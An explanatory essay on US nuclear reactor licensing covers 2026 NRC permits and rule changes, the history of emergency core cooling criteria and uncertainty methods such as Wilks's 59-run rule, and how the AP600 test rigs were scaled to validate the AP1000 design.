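The NRC issued two more permits for new types of power plant in 2026. In September it allowed the Tennessee Valley Authority to build a small water-cooled reactor at Clinch River, after a review that the NRC (2026) says took 14 months. In November it approved four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that this was the first American construction permit for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in nearly 60 years.

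Developers can now also apply under Part 53, a newer set of rules for reactors of any technology. The findings it requires for a construction permit, as given in CustomsMobile's *Issuance of construction permits*, closely follow those in section 50.35. TerraPower expects to be the first applicant to use Part 53, for its operating licence, according to the NRC's *Response to TerraPower for Fee Exemption Request* (2026). The NRC would then decide on Kemmerer's construction permit and operating licence under different sets of rules. In December 2026 it was still writing key guidance for Part 53.

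### The push for faster approval

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the NRC to speed up licensing and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The resulting rules affect evidence, hearings and independent review.

The first major reactor rule that the NRC completed under the order lets applicants support a commercial design with analyses and test data from demonstration reactors authorised by the Department of Energy or the Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025). Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), which reproduces the agency's announcement, adds that applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Applying a tested aircraft seat's results to a modified seat raises the same problem. Data from a real reactor could be far better evidence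 than a calculation alone, provided the NRC examines those differences closely and doesn't treat another department's approval as proof.

A second rule shortens contested hearings. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule* (2026), the NRC aims to finish most of them in about a year and the simplest in about six months. A hearing will begin soon after the agency agrees to consider an objection, rather than after the staff finish their technical review. Licensing standards stay the same.

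In November 2026 the NRC also announced that it would narrow the advisory committee's work to concentrate on new kinds of reactor and other issues important to safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Larger changes were still only proposals, including a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that Patel calls possibly the most consequential in a generation (*NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026).

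Supporters of these changes have a reasonable case. Hearings often took years, and a slow review is not necessarily careful. The NRC's staff finished the Kemmerer review nine months early and attribute this to a dedicated team, more use of audits and shorter documents. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the advisory committee's expertise is most valuable on new and safety-significant questions. Some delay at the permit stage also adds little safety, because the reactor cannot run until the NRC has made its second decision.

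That last argument holds only if the operating-licence review stays demanding. A quick permit usually leaves more questions for that review, when the owner has the most to lose and the NRC is again under pressure to decide quickly. Opponents may also have to prepare their objections before they can read the staff's completed safety evaluation. Someone must also decide which designs are new enough to go to the advisory committee. Fermi 1 would surely have qualified, but a company could present a significant change as a minor variation on an approved reactor, much as Boeing described MCAS as an addition to an existing function.

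None of the three power projects that received construction permits in 2026 has reached the decision on whether it may operate. TerraPower's subsidiary expects to finish building Kemmerer by the end of February 2031.

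## Emergency core cooling: from fixed pessimistic assumptions to stated uncertainty

A company that wants to build or run a reactor has to calculate how accidents would unfold without staging them. The most closely studied is the loss of cooling water through a large broken pipe. American regulators at first knew little about this accident, so they required companies to use pessimistic assumptions. They later let companies calculate what would probably happen, as long as they also estimated how wrong the calculation might be.

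### A large pipe breaks

In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, pumps drive water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at around 300°C. The main pipes are about 30 inches (76 centimetres) across. If one of them broke in two, the pressure would collapse within seconds, and most of the water would boil or rush out through the break. Losing the water would stop the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the fuel would go on producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of full power. A reactor that normally produces 3,000 megawatts of heat would initially still produce about 180 megawatts, with very little water left to carry it away.

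The fuel consists of uranium oxide pellets inside thin zirconium-alloy tubes, called cladding. Very hot zirconium reacts with steam, which releases heat and hydrogen and makes the metal brittle. The emergency core cooling system, a set of tanks and pumps, has to get water back over the fuel before the cladding becomes so brittle that the cold water could shatter it.

Breaking a pipe in a working power plant to test its emergency cooling would wreck the plant and, if the cooling failed, endanger the public. One test would not be enough in any case, because Section 50.46 of the federal nuclear regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, requires companies to consider breaks of different sizes and locations, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. No power reactor has had such a break by accident, so engineers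 have no full-scale case to compare with their calculations.

### The Idaho tests and the hearing

In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the Atomic Energy Commission's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. They heated a simulated core with electricity, let the cooling water escape through a simulated break, and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept most of the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the break.

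The model differed from a power reactor in many ways, including its single cooling loop and very narrow vessel, so the result did not show that a real system would fail. But the result undermined confidence in the computer programs, which had not led engineers to expect it. In June 1971 the Commission issued interim criteria, including a 2,300°F limit on cladding temperature. Opponents of new plants challenged the criteria in one licensing case after another, and the Commission decided to hold a single national hearing.

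The hearing ran from January 1972 to July 1973 and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The Union of Concerned Scientists, represented by the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford, argued that nobody had shown the programs could predict the accident. The manufacturers replied that the Idaho model was unrepresentative and that their calculations were pessimistic enough to make up for gaps in the evidence. Under questioning, several of the Commission's own staff and scientists from Oak Ridge National Laboratory said they shared some of the critics' doubts.

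The critics had the stronger argument about the evidence. A pessimistic assumption protects against an error only if the margin it adds is larger than the error, and in 1972 nobody had the experiments to compare the two. However, the critics could not show that the cooling systems would fail, and the Commission kept licensing reactors. It tightened the limits and specified how companies had to do the calculation.

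### The limits and Appendix K

The Commission adopted the rule in December 1973 and published it in January 1974. It lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C). Oxidation may not consume more than 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness at any point, or about a tenth of a millimetre for typical cladding. The hydrogen released may not exceed 1 per cent of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must also keep a shape that water can cool, and the system must keep removing heat for as long as necessary.

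According to the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a set of proposed rules from July 2026, the Commission meant the temperature and oxidation limits to keep the cladding intact enough to hold the pellets in separate rods. It accepted that some rods would swell and burst, but it wanted to keep the pellets from falling into a heap that would be hard to cool, and the swelling from blocking the flow of water. In choosing the limits, the Commission relied heavily on tests at Oak Ridge, where researchers had heated rings of cladding in steam and then squeezed them to find out when they became brittle.

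Appendix K to the regulations specified how to calculate the values that companies compared with these limits. Its main assumptions include the following.

| Part of the calculation | What Appendix K requires |
|---|---|
| Reactor power | Normally 2 per cent above the licensed level, to allow for measurement error |
| Heat from radioactive decay | 20 per cent more than a standard curve published in 1971 |
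| Reaction of zirconium with steam | An equation from 1962, which later experiments showed to be too high near the temperature limit |
| Emergency water injected while steam is still rushing out | For breaks in the pipes that feed the reactor, count all of it as lost |
| Fuel that has dried out | No return to efficient boiling while the pressure is still falling, even if the program predicts it |
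| Emergency equipment | The most damaging single failure happens at the same time |

The fourth assumption was based on the result of the Idaho tests but was slightly more pessimistic. A company had to assume that no water would get past the steam, so it did not have to predict how much would.

Several pessimistic assumptions together can produce a very unlikely case. Suppose five independent quantities each have a 5 per cent chance of being worse than the value a company assumes. The chance that all five are worse at once is

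0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about one in three million. This is reassuring about those five quantities, but it leaves out anything missing from the model.

### LOFT: accidents in a small reactor

The Commission had also been planning a larger experiment, the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), since the early 1960s. LOFT was a working reactor in Idaho, built so that engineers could subject it to accidents. It produced up to 50 megawatts of heat and had about one-sixtieth the volume of a large commercial plant. Its fuel rods were five and a half feet long, compared with about twelve feet in a commercial reactor.

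Engineers ran the first large-break test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, almost five years after the Commission adopted the rule. With the reactor at about half power, the measured cladding temperature peaked at about 960°F (516°C). In the second test, in May 1979, the reactor was at about three-quarters power and the peak was about 1,185°F (641°C).

The temperatures analysts had predicted before each test were too high. Within about the first ten seconds, water had moved back up through the core and cooled the fuel, which the programs had not predicted. The thermometers on the outside of the cladding may also have helped to cool it, which would account for some of the difference.

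The tests were good news about safety, but they showed that the programs had failed to predict an important part of the accident. Although the error happened to be on the safe side, a test in June 1982 showed why engineers could not count on that. In that test, they switched off the main pumps almost immediately and disconnected the flywheels that normally keep the pumps turning for a while. The early cooling did not occur, and the cladding reached about 1,480°F (805°C). All three results were far below 2,200°F, but the early cooling depended on how the pumps behaved, so a company could rely on it only if its program could predict when it would happen.

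LOFT could not show whether emergency water would get past the steam in a full-size vessel. In the 1980s German engineers built a test rig near Mannheim with a full-size vessel and no nuclear fuel. In its tests, steam held the water back on the side nearest the break, but much of the water ran down the far side. The small Idaho vessel had been too narrow for the flow to divide like this. The manufacturers had been right on this point when they called the model unrepresentative in 1972, although they did not yet have the full-scale evidence.

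The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, between the first two LOFT tests. Water escaped through a valve stuck open. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and cut it back, and about half the core melted. Regulators had concentrated on large breaks and given much less thought to small ones and to what operators might do. The LOFT engineers turned to smaller leaks later that year, and the NRC added requirements for checking small-break models.

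### Realistic calculations from 1988

By the 1980s the NRC had enough experimental results to judge Appendix K. Its *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (Regulatory Guide 1.157, 1989) describes the prescribed methods as highly conservative, because the real cladding temperatures would be much lower than the calculated ones. Some plants had to operate under restrictions that added nothing to safety. Engineers at the NRC and in industry were also spending time on calculations with assumptions they knew were physically wrong.

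In September 1988 the NRC changed the rule to let companies either keep using Appendix K or use an evaluation model that described the accident realistically. A company that chose a realistic model had to compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results and show "a high level of probability" that the plant would stay within the limits, which did not change. The rule gives no number for "high", but the NRC accepts 95 per cent in its guidance.

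Under the guide, a realistic model should predict the average of the experimental results, whereas a pessimistic model is meant to give a value that few results exceed. If a company cannot model an effect, it should normally account for it in the stated uncertainty instead of adding a deliberate error to the calculation. An official can then see how much of the result is prediction and how much is allowance for uncertainty.

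The NRC said companies should generally not apply a formula outside the range of the experiments it was fitted to. If they had to, they should estimate the extra uncertainty, using the laws of physics and calculations that vary the assumptions. Those laws and calculations are also reasons to trust a reactor model slightly beyond its validation domain. Mass and energy are conserved at any scale, even if a fitted formula for boiling does not hold.

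Companies had a commercial reason to want the change, because a lower calculated temperature can allow a plant to run at higher power or with fewer restrictions on its fuel. Either one uses up some of the margin between the calculated temperature and the limit. The NRC argued that safety is best served by decisions based on realistic calculations. That seems right for hazards that engineers understand. But a margin that is unnecessary for those hazards may also protect against ones nobody has thought of, and a company that uses it to run at higher power loses that protection.

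### How to combine the uncertainties

The NRC also had to show that such a calculation was possible. In 1989, a group of experts working for the agency published a method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty, or CSAU. They demonstrated it on a large break in a Westinghouse plant with four cooling loops.

The analysts first choose an accident, a plant and a version of the computer program, which they freeze so that nobody can adjust it later to improve the results. Experts then list the physical processes in each stage of the accident and rank them by their effect on the result that matters, here the peak cladding temperature. For example, the heat stored in the fuel matters a great deal in the first seconds, while the way water rises through the core matters later. Without a ranking, analysts would have to study hundreds of processes in equal detail.

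The next step is to compare the program with experiments. Some tests isolate one process, such as heat transfer from a hot rod to steam, and show how far off the program's formula for it may be. Others, such as those at LOFT, include the whole cooling circuit and show whether the program handles the processes correctly when they affect one another.

Analysts also have to check scaling, or whether results from small test equipment apply to a large reactor. They compare the ratios that govern behaviour in each, such as the force of rising steam relative to the weight of falling water. If a ratio differs between the two, they estimate the effect and add an allowance for it. The narrow vessel in the Idaho tests of 1970 and 1971 would have failed this check.

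Finally the analysts combine the uncertainties. If the errors are independent and each has a roughly proportional effect on the temperature, the total standard deviation is

σ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + ...)

Suppose three sources of error have standard deviations of 100, 80 and 60°F. Together they give about 141°F, not 240°F, because all three are unlikely to be large in the same direction. If the most likely peak temperature is 1,600°F and the errors follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of outcomes lie below

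1,600 + (1.645 × 141) ≈ 1,832°F

which leaves 368°F before the limit.

In a real accident, a small change in one quantity can alter the effect of another. The CSAU group therefore ran the full program for selected combinations of inputs, fitted a simpler formula to the results and used the formula to calculate many thousands of cases. In 95 per cent of those cases, the temperature stayed hundreds of degrees below the limit. But this approach needs many more runs as the number of uncertain inputs grows. Trying every combination of three values for ten inputs would take 59,049 runs.

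### The 59-run rule

In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks published a theorem that offers a way around this problem. German reactor analysts developed the approach for safety calculations, and American fuel companies were using it in licensing by the early 2000s.

The analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution. For each run they draw a value for every input at random and calculate the accident with those values. Let q be the temperature that 95 per cent of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows q, but each run has a 0.95 chance of falling below it. The chance that all of n independent runs fall below it is

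0.95ⁿ

If at least one run reaches q or more, then the highest run is a safe upper estimate of q. The chance of this is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 58 runs it is 0.949, just short of 95 per cent. For 59 runs it is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.9515

Analysts can run the program 59 times, take the highest temperature and say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of possible outcomes lie at or below it (a 95/95 statement). If that temperature is below 2,200°F, the company has a strong argument that it meets the "high probability" standard for temperature.

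The number of runs required does not depend on how many inputs are uncertain or on the shape of the distribution of results. That makes the method attractive when a program takes hours or days to run. If a company wants a joint statement about temperature, oxidation and hydrogen, the usual extension of the theorem requires 124 runs.

The runs have to be random and independent, and the analysts have to fix their number in advance. If a team dislikes its first set of 59, runs a second and reports whichever has the lower maximum, its confidence falls from 95.15 per cent to

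0.9515² ≈ 0.905

or about 90 per cent. Runs in which the program crashes are another problem. If it tends to crash in the most severe cases, leaving those cases out makes the plant look safer than it is.

The highest of 59 runs also varies widely from one set of runs to the next. It has about a 45 per cent chance of lying in the top 1 per cent of all possible results, so two teams with identical models can report quite different temperatures. A company can get a steadier figure by doing more runs and taking the second highest of 93 or the third highest of 124, both of which support the same 95/95 statement.

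A more basic limitation is that the 95 per cent refers to outcomes of the model, given the inputs and distributions that the analysts chose. If they make a distribution too narrow, the theorem still holds, but it applies to the wrong distribution. If the program leaves out a process that would add 300°F, all 59 runs leave it out, and more runs would not correct the omission. The 95 per cent applies to the real reactor only to the extent that the experiments and the scaling analysis have captured everything important.

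The results also depend on the analysts' choices. From 2004, an international exercise called BEMUSE asked teams in several countries to calculate the 1982 LOFT test and then a large break in a full-size plant. Most used methods based on Wilks's theorem, but their uncertainty ranges had very different widths, largely because the teams had chosen different inputs and distributions. The three teams that modelled the same aircraft seat for the FAA had a similar problem, even though they shared a manual.

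A 95/95 statement is much weaker than the 99.9999 per cent that Button suggested for aircraft. Regulators can accept it here because it applies only after a large pipe has already broken. Suppose such a break happens once in 100,000 years of reactor operation, and 5 per cent of breaks lead to temperatures above the limit. The combined frequency is

10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or once in two million reactor-years. Going slightly over the limit would not necessarily cause a release of radioactive material either, since the plant would still have a containment building. But the calculation depends on a good estimate of how often pipes break, which comes from a different model.

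### Reviewing the model and correcting it

The NRC later extended its advice to other kinds of accident. Regulatory Guide 1.203, announced in the Federal Register notice *Regulatory Guide* (2006), describes how companies should develop and test evaluation models. Its process is much like CSAU's. Analysts define the model's purpose, decide which processes matter, assemble experiments, build the model and then assess it. Companies did not have to revise models that the NRC had already approved.

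The NRC's *Review of Transient and Accident Analysis Methods* (2005) contains the agency's instructions to its reviewers. Companies have to test the exact version of the model they submit, because even a small change can have unintended effects. They also have to use the same program settings for the experiments as for the plant. Otherwise they could tune the program to each experiment and then use different settings for the plant, where there would be no measurements to check the results against.

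Reviewers also look for errors that cancel out. A program might predict the right cladding temperature because it underestimates the steam flow and overestimates the cooling from each kilogram of steam. These errors might not cancel in a larger plant, so the NRC wants companies to compare the model with every important measurement in a test. The FAA compares the whole curve of a simulated crash with the measured one for much the same reason.

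Records from working plants usually provide only supporting evidence, because the plants' instruments do not measure in enough detail to test individual parts of a model. The documents also have to be clear enough for a qualified engineer to follow without asking the people who wrote them.

The NRC can also check a company's results with its own calculations, so its staff do not have to rely entirely on the company's analysts. It paid for the development of several accident simulation programs, including TRAC and RELAP5, and now maintains a successor called TRACE. But its calculations are not fully independent of the companies', since some companies developed their programs from the NRC's, and the NRC and the companies rely on many of the same experiments. If the NRC's program and a company's program leave out the same process, their results can agree and still be wrong.

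A company remains responsible for its model after approval. Under section 50.46, a company that finds an error affecting the calculated peak temperature has to estimate the effect and report it at least once a year. If the effect is more than 50°F, the company has to report it within 30 days and propose a schedule for a new analysis or other action. If the corrected result breaks one of the limits, the company has to propose immediate steps to bring the plant back into compliance.

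The 50°F threshold applies to the sum of the sizes of the changes, regardless of direction. If one correction raises the temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 25°F, the net change is 5°F but the total is 55°F, so the company has to report within 30 days. The rule is sensible because two sizeable errors are evidence of an unreliable model even if they offset each other.

The reporting duty gave the NRC a way to deal with an error that engineers found in some approved models, which underestimated how hot old fuel gets. Uranium oxide conducts heat less well the longer it has been in a reactor, so the pellets become hotter and have more heat to release if the cooling water is lost. In 2009 and 2011 the NRC warned companies that some models left out this effect or made it too small. The companies had to work out the consequences for their plants, and some reported that their calculated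 temperatures changed by well over 50°F. Some of the affected models were realistic ones with stated uncertainties, but their 95/95 statements had not covered the error.

### Doubts about the oxidation limit

Later experiments also cast doubt on one of the limits. The Oak Ridge tests had used new cladding, but cladding in a reactor corrodes for years and absorbs hydrogen. Researchers in a programme that began in 1997 found that this hydrogen makes the cladding brittle sooner during an accident. Oxygen can also enter from the inside, where the cladding touches the fuel, and in some conditions the protective oxide layer breaks down and corrosion speeds up. The NRC acknowledges that cladding within both the 2,200°F and 17 per cent limits may not always stay ductile (able to bend without breaking).

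The limits were validated on new cladding but also applied to used cladding, so their application domain, in the terms used for aircraft models, extended beyond their validation domain. The gap widened as companies kept fuel in their reactors longer.

Long use also affects the pellets. Experiments in the early 1980s showed that fuel could break into small pieces during an accident and settle into the swollen part of a rod, concentrating the heat there. The NRC found in 1984 that the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K would more than offset this effect. An advantage of the old method was that its margins covered a hazard its designers had not known about. The NRC recognised that realistic models had smaller margins and expected their developers to include the effect explicitly.

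In 2006 researchers at the Halden reactor in Norway tested a fuel rod that had been used far beyond the American limit. The rod burst and lost a large amount of fuel, and more than 40 per cent of the fuel was almost powder. The NRC's researchers concluded in 2008 that the existing limit was probably low enough to prevent significant fuel loss, but they recommended changing the rule on cladding.

That change has still not happened. The NRC published a proposal, *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014), and its staff sent the commissioners a final draft in 2016. The commissioners returned it in April 2024 and told the staff to reconsider the problem together with fuel fragmentation and the low probability of large breaks.

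In 2022, Ralph Meyer petitioned the NRC to drop the temperature and oxidation limits and instead limit the share of fuel rods that burst to 1 per cent in a small break and 10 per cent in a large one. He said that German plants already had to meet these limits. He argued that calculations of temperature and oxidation near a burst are very uncertain and that the existing limits do not prevent fuel from coming loose. The NRC's *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025) records that the agency refused the petition, which two fuel suppliers and two industry groups had opposed. The NRC said it was dealing with emergency cooling through a risk-based approach, and that research gave it reasonable assurance that any loose fuel would not prevent cooling on a large scale at the levels of fuel use it now allows.

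Meyer's proposal would have limited something close to the actual danger. However, he based his percentages on engineering judgement and suggested that research should establish a technical basis for them, so the NRC would have replaced one imperfect limit with another. The delay in correcting the existing limit is harder to defend. The NRC checks every year that plants remain safe in spite of the new findings, which may be adequate protection. But a company can still comply with the 17 per cent limit without showing that the limit's purpose has been met.

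### The proposal of July 2026

The overhaul of reactor licensing described in the previous section includes a voluntary alternative to section 50.46 that would divide pipe breaks into two groups by size. In most existing pressurised-water reactors, the dividing line would be the size of the largest pipe attached to the main cooling loops, which typically has an inside diameter of 10 or 11 inches. The rules for breaks up to that size would stay much as they are, including the 95 per cent standard.

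For larger breaks, companies would still have to show that the plant could cope, but they could use a central estimate with no allowance for uncertainty. They also would not have to assume that another piece of equipment failed or that the plant lost outside power. A plant whose central estimate is exactly at a limit would have about an even chance of exceeding it in such a break, as would a wing with no calculated margin. The present rule is meant to keep that chance to about one in twenty or less.

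The NRC justifies this by the rarity of large breaks. It asked a panel of experts to estimate how often pipes of different sizes would break. It started from the size estimated to break once in 100,000 reactor-years, then increased that size to allow for uncertainty and for pipes more likely to fail. The panel's work dates from the 2000s, and the agency has since checked it against newer calculations of how cracks grow, operating experience, and the views of its own specialists and two members of the original panel. It found the estimates still valid or pessimistic. It would also require inspections of welds in the largest pipes, because the estimates assume that inspectors will find cracks before they grow.

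The argument is reasonable, since a rule that treats very rare accidents the same as more likely ones can divert effort from the more likely ones. But much of the safety case would then depend on estimates of events that have never happened, rather than on a model of cooling that engineers have compared with many experiments. The NRC says these estimates represent typical plants and may not cover every plant, so each company would have to show that they apply to its own plants.

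The alternative rule would omit the 2,200°F and 17 per cent limits. The NRC would instead put a temperature limit and updated criteria for brittleness into guidance, which would make it easier to license new kinds of fuel and to respond to research. Companies that adopted the alternative would have to address the findings about hydrogen, while the others could continue under the old limits. A company could also argue that some loose fuel is acceptable if water can still cool it.

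The overhaul would also change who checks the models. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) explains that a company with an acceptable programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification could make some changes to its methods without the NRC review they now need. This would reward companies that maintain their models well. The NRC would approve the process and leave more of the individual judgements to the company, as the aircraft seat makers had asked the FAA to do. A sled test can expose a mistake in a seat maker's process, but there would be no equivalent test for a large pipe break.

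The public could comment until 31 August 2026. The NRC's February schedule, *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), gave 23 November as the date for publishing the final rule. The overhaul was still not final in late October, when the rule on demonstration reactors became the first major rule completed under the president's order, according to gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026). The version of section 50.46 in force in July 2026 still contained both limits from 1974 and the choice between Appendix K and a realistic model.

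## From AP600 to AP1000: predicting a large reactor from small test rigs

Most of the reactors discussed so far rely on pumps to get water back into the core after an accident. The AP600, which Westinghouse designed in the 1990s, instead uses gravity, compressed gas, natural circulation (hot water rises and cold water sinks) and valves that can open on battery power for emergency cooling. The NRC certified the design in December 1999, but nobody built one. Westinghouse then enlarged it into the AP1000, the type at Vogtle, which produces about 1,100 megawatts of electricity instead of 600. When Westinghouse applied for certification of the AP1000 in March 2002, the NRC had to decide how far experiments designed for the smaller reactor could support predictions about the larger one.

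### Cooling by gravity

The NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Report Related to Certification of the AP1000 Standard Design* (2004) describes what should happen after a small pipe break. Two tanks of cold water at the same pressure as the reactor begin to drain into it. When either tank is down to 67.5 per cent full, a first set of valves opens to let steam out and lower the pressure, and timers then open the second and third sets. Two more tanks, pressurised with nitrogen, inject their water once the pressure falls below about 700 pounds per square inch (psi). The fourth and last set of valves opens when the first pair of tanks is down to 20 per cent full. A much larger tank can then drain into the reactor by gravity.

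That last step works only if the pressure in the reactor is within about 14 psi of the pressure in the containment building around it. That difference is roughly the pressure under 10 metres of water, and less than 1 per cent of the reactor's normal pressure. A tank of water has very little pressure to spare, whereas a pump usually has some, so if steam escapes a little more slowly than predicted, the water arrives late.

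The NRC considered passive systems simpler in concept than pumped ones but potentially more vulnerable to unexpected interactions. Each stage triggers the next, water can take several paths, and the industry had very little experience with such systems other than the nitrogen-driven tanks.

Section 50.43(e) of the federal nuclear regulations deals with designs like this. During the AP1000 review its conditions were in Part 52. Under the text that CustomsMobile reproduces, the NRC may approve the design only if:

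1. analysis, appropriate test programmes, experience or a combination of these has demonstrated how each safety feature performs;
2. the same kinds of evidence show that the features' effects on one another are acceptable;
3. there are enough data on the features to assess the computer programs used in the safety analysis, over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions.

The alternative is to test a prototype plant, which eCFR defines as one similar to the standard design "in all features and size", perhaps with extra equipment to protect the public during the tests. Westinghouse chose analysis and smaller experiments. The third condition was the hardest to meet that way, because the validation domain of its programs had to cover accidents in a reactor hundreds of times larger than the rigs. Part 53 keeps a similar requirement. Its *§ 53.440 Design requirements* lists prototype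 testing among the kinds of evidence an applicant may combine.

### Three model reactors

Engineers studied the AP600 in three rigs that reproduced its whole cooling system, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel.

| Rig | Height | Size compared with the AP600 | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPES-2, Piacenza, Italy | Full | 1/395 of the volume | Full |
| APEX, Oregon State University | One quarter | 1/192 of the volume | Reduced |
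| ROSA, Japan | Full | About 1/30 of the tubes in the emergency heat exchanger | Full |

Westinghouse used SPES-2 and APEX to validate its programs, and the NRC sponsored the tests in ROSA as an independent check.

A tall, thin rig like SPES-2 keeps the full height of water that drives the flow, but it has far too much metal for the water it holds. SPES-2 lost too much heat early in a test, and later its hot metal produced too much steam. The engineers raised the heater power to compensate for the heat loss and enlarged the fourth-stage vents to compensate for the extra steam. The larger vents made the rig a poor model of the low-pressure part of the accident, for which APEX was better suited.

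Westinghouse also tested some components separately. It tested the first three valve stages in Italy with full-size piping, but did not test the fourth stage by itself. It tested the emergency heat exchanger design with three straight tubes, although the real tubes are C-shaped. The NRC gave the company the starting conditions from two ROSA tests with C-shaped tubes and asked it to calculate the temperatures without seeing the results. The predictions were within a few degrees of the measurements.

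### How scaling analysis works

Scaling analysis, also part of the CSAU method, compares the ratios that govern how a small rig and the full-size plant behave. It starts from physical equations, unlike an AI scaling law. The NRC's *Applicability of AP600 Standard Plant Design Analysis Codes, Test Program and Exemptions* (2002) describes the steps.

After experts rank the physical processes, analysts write equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy, and rearrange them into ratios in which the units cancel. One ratio compares the resistance of the pipes with the buoyancy that drives water through them. If this ratio is the same in the rig and the plant, the balance between the two forces is the same in both, whatever their size.

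The analysts divide the rig's value by the plant's. They consider the process adequately scaled if the ratio is between 0.5 and 2, and distorted otherwise. A distortion may not matter if the process has little effect in either the rig or the plant. The method still leaves room for judgement. For the AP600, Westinghouse's main analysis used about 40 of these ratios, while Brookhaven National Laboratory, working for the NRC, used 127.

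### The dispute over water carried away by steam

Westinghouse's *Conclusions and Application of Scaling Studies* (2001) argued that the AP600 experiments were sufficient for the AP1000. The two reactors had the same layout, and Westinghouse had enlarged the main components to suit the AP1000's higher power. It acknowledged that "distortions are inevitable in any test facility", but said that each important phase of an accident had at least one rig that represented it adequately. SPES-2 covered the high-pressure phases and APEX the low-pressure ones.

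The NRC's staff accepted most of this in March 2002. They agreed, for example, that the tests of the first three valve stages still applied, because those valves were identical in the two designs. Their main objection concerned the fourth stage. When its valves open, steam rushes out of the reactor and can carry away some of the water that cools the core. The mixture of steam and water is also harder to vent than steam alone, so the pressure falls more slowly and the gravity-fed water is delayed. The reactor is expected to contain the least water during this period.

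The staff estimated the effect in the space just above the core. The amount of water that each kilogram of steam carries upwards, E, depends on the steam's speed, v:

E ∝ vⁿ

where n is generally 3 or more. The AP1000's core is 75 per cent more powerful, but the space above it is nearly the same as in the AP600, so the steam moves about 1.75 times as fast. With n equal to 3, E rises by a factor of

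1.75³ ≈ 5.36

A rig that reproduced the AP600 perfectly would therefore have a scaling ratio for the AP1000 of

1 ÷ 5.36 ≈ 0.19

which is far below the minimum of 0.5. Westinghouse had not included this process in its scaling analysis.

Westinghouse had analysed the point at which steam begins to lift water out of the main pipe and into the branch leading to the fourth-stage valves. The scaling ratio was 0.69 for the APEX test rig, which is acceptable, and 0.14 for SPES-2, which is not. But the NRC doubted the formula behind these figures because it came from experiments in which the main pipe was more than ten times as wide as the branch. In the AP1000, the main pipe is 31 inches across and the branch 14 inches, so the main pipe is about 2.2 times as wide. Westinghouse had therefore used the formula outside the range in which it was validated to show that its experiments applied to the AP1000.

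The company's computer program for small breaks, NOTRUMP, had a similar weakness. It assumed steam would start to carry water into the branch at a fixed water level, however fast the steam was moving. When the steam was moving fast, the program could underestimate the water lost and overestimate how quickly the pressure would fall. Both errors would make the reactor look safer.

Westinghouse replied that it needed no more data because the APEX tests had already shown a good deal of water leaving with the steam. The staff disagreed and told the company to either obtain measurements at AP1000 steam flows or properly justify its models.

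The staff also questioned how NOTRUMP modeled the heat exchanger. Westinghouse admitted that the program could overestimate the heat removed when water flowed through the tubes faster than 1.5 feet per second. It proposed to halve the heat-transfer area in the calculation if the flow stayed above that speed for a "significant period of time". The NRC's own program predicted that it would do so for most of the accident, so the staff asked Westinghouse to define "significant" and to show that halving the area was enough.

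The NRC's and Westinghouse's programs also gave different results for a complete break of one of the pipes that bring emergency water into the reactor. The NRC's program predicted that the top of the core would be uncovered for a time, though the fuel would stay below its normal operating temperature. Westinghouse's program predicted that the core would stay covered. The staff did not compare the results in detail because Westinghouse had used out-of-date design data.

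The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) generally agreed with the staff's conclusions, according to the transcript of a March 2003 NRC meeting on the water carried away by steam. In a 2004 letter quoted by the NRC, the committee called lowering the pressure "the most important safety function" in the design. It wanted each plant's owner to inspect and test the fourth-stage valves, which are opened by a small explosive charge (squib valves), to verify that they met their specifications.

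### Rebuilding the rig

The dispute led to new experiments. In 2002 engineers rebuilt APEX to represent the AP1000. They raised its heating power by 67 per cent, enlarged the fourth-stage vents by 76 per cent and redesigned the space above the core. They kept the existing steam generators because they were already larger than the tests required.

The U.S. Department of Energy sponsored tests of accidents that the plant must be able to withstand. These accidents included complete breaks of an emergency water pipe and two-inch breaks in a main pipe, each with one of the four fourth-stage valves disabled. The simulated core stayed cool in all of these tests. The NRC then ran eight harsher tests, with two or more safety failures at once. *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* (2005) reports that the core heated up in only two of them. The tests also confirmed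 that steam carried a large amount of water out through the fourth-stage valves.

The rebuilt rig still had distortions. The scaling analysis suggested that when the water level above the core was low, steam would carry away four to six times as much water in APEX as in the real reactor. That makes the rig a severe test of whether the core stays covered, but a less exact test of how well a computer program can predict water loss in a real AP1000.

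The new measurements exposed deficiencies in Westinghouse's model of small breaks. The NRC says the analysis needed supplementary calculations and studies of how the results changed with different assumptions, and it then accepted the model for the AP1000. Westinghouse's prediction that the core would stay cool held up in the rebuilt rig, but the staff had been right to ask for more data because the AP600 experiments had not been enough to validate the program behind that prediction.

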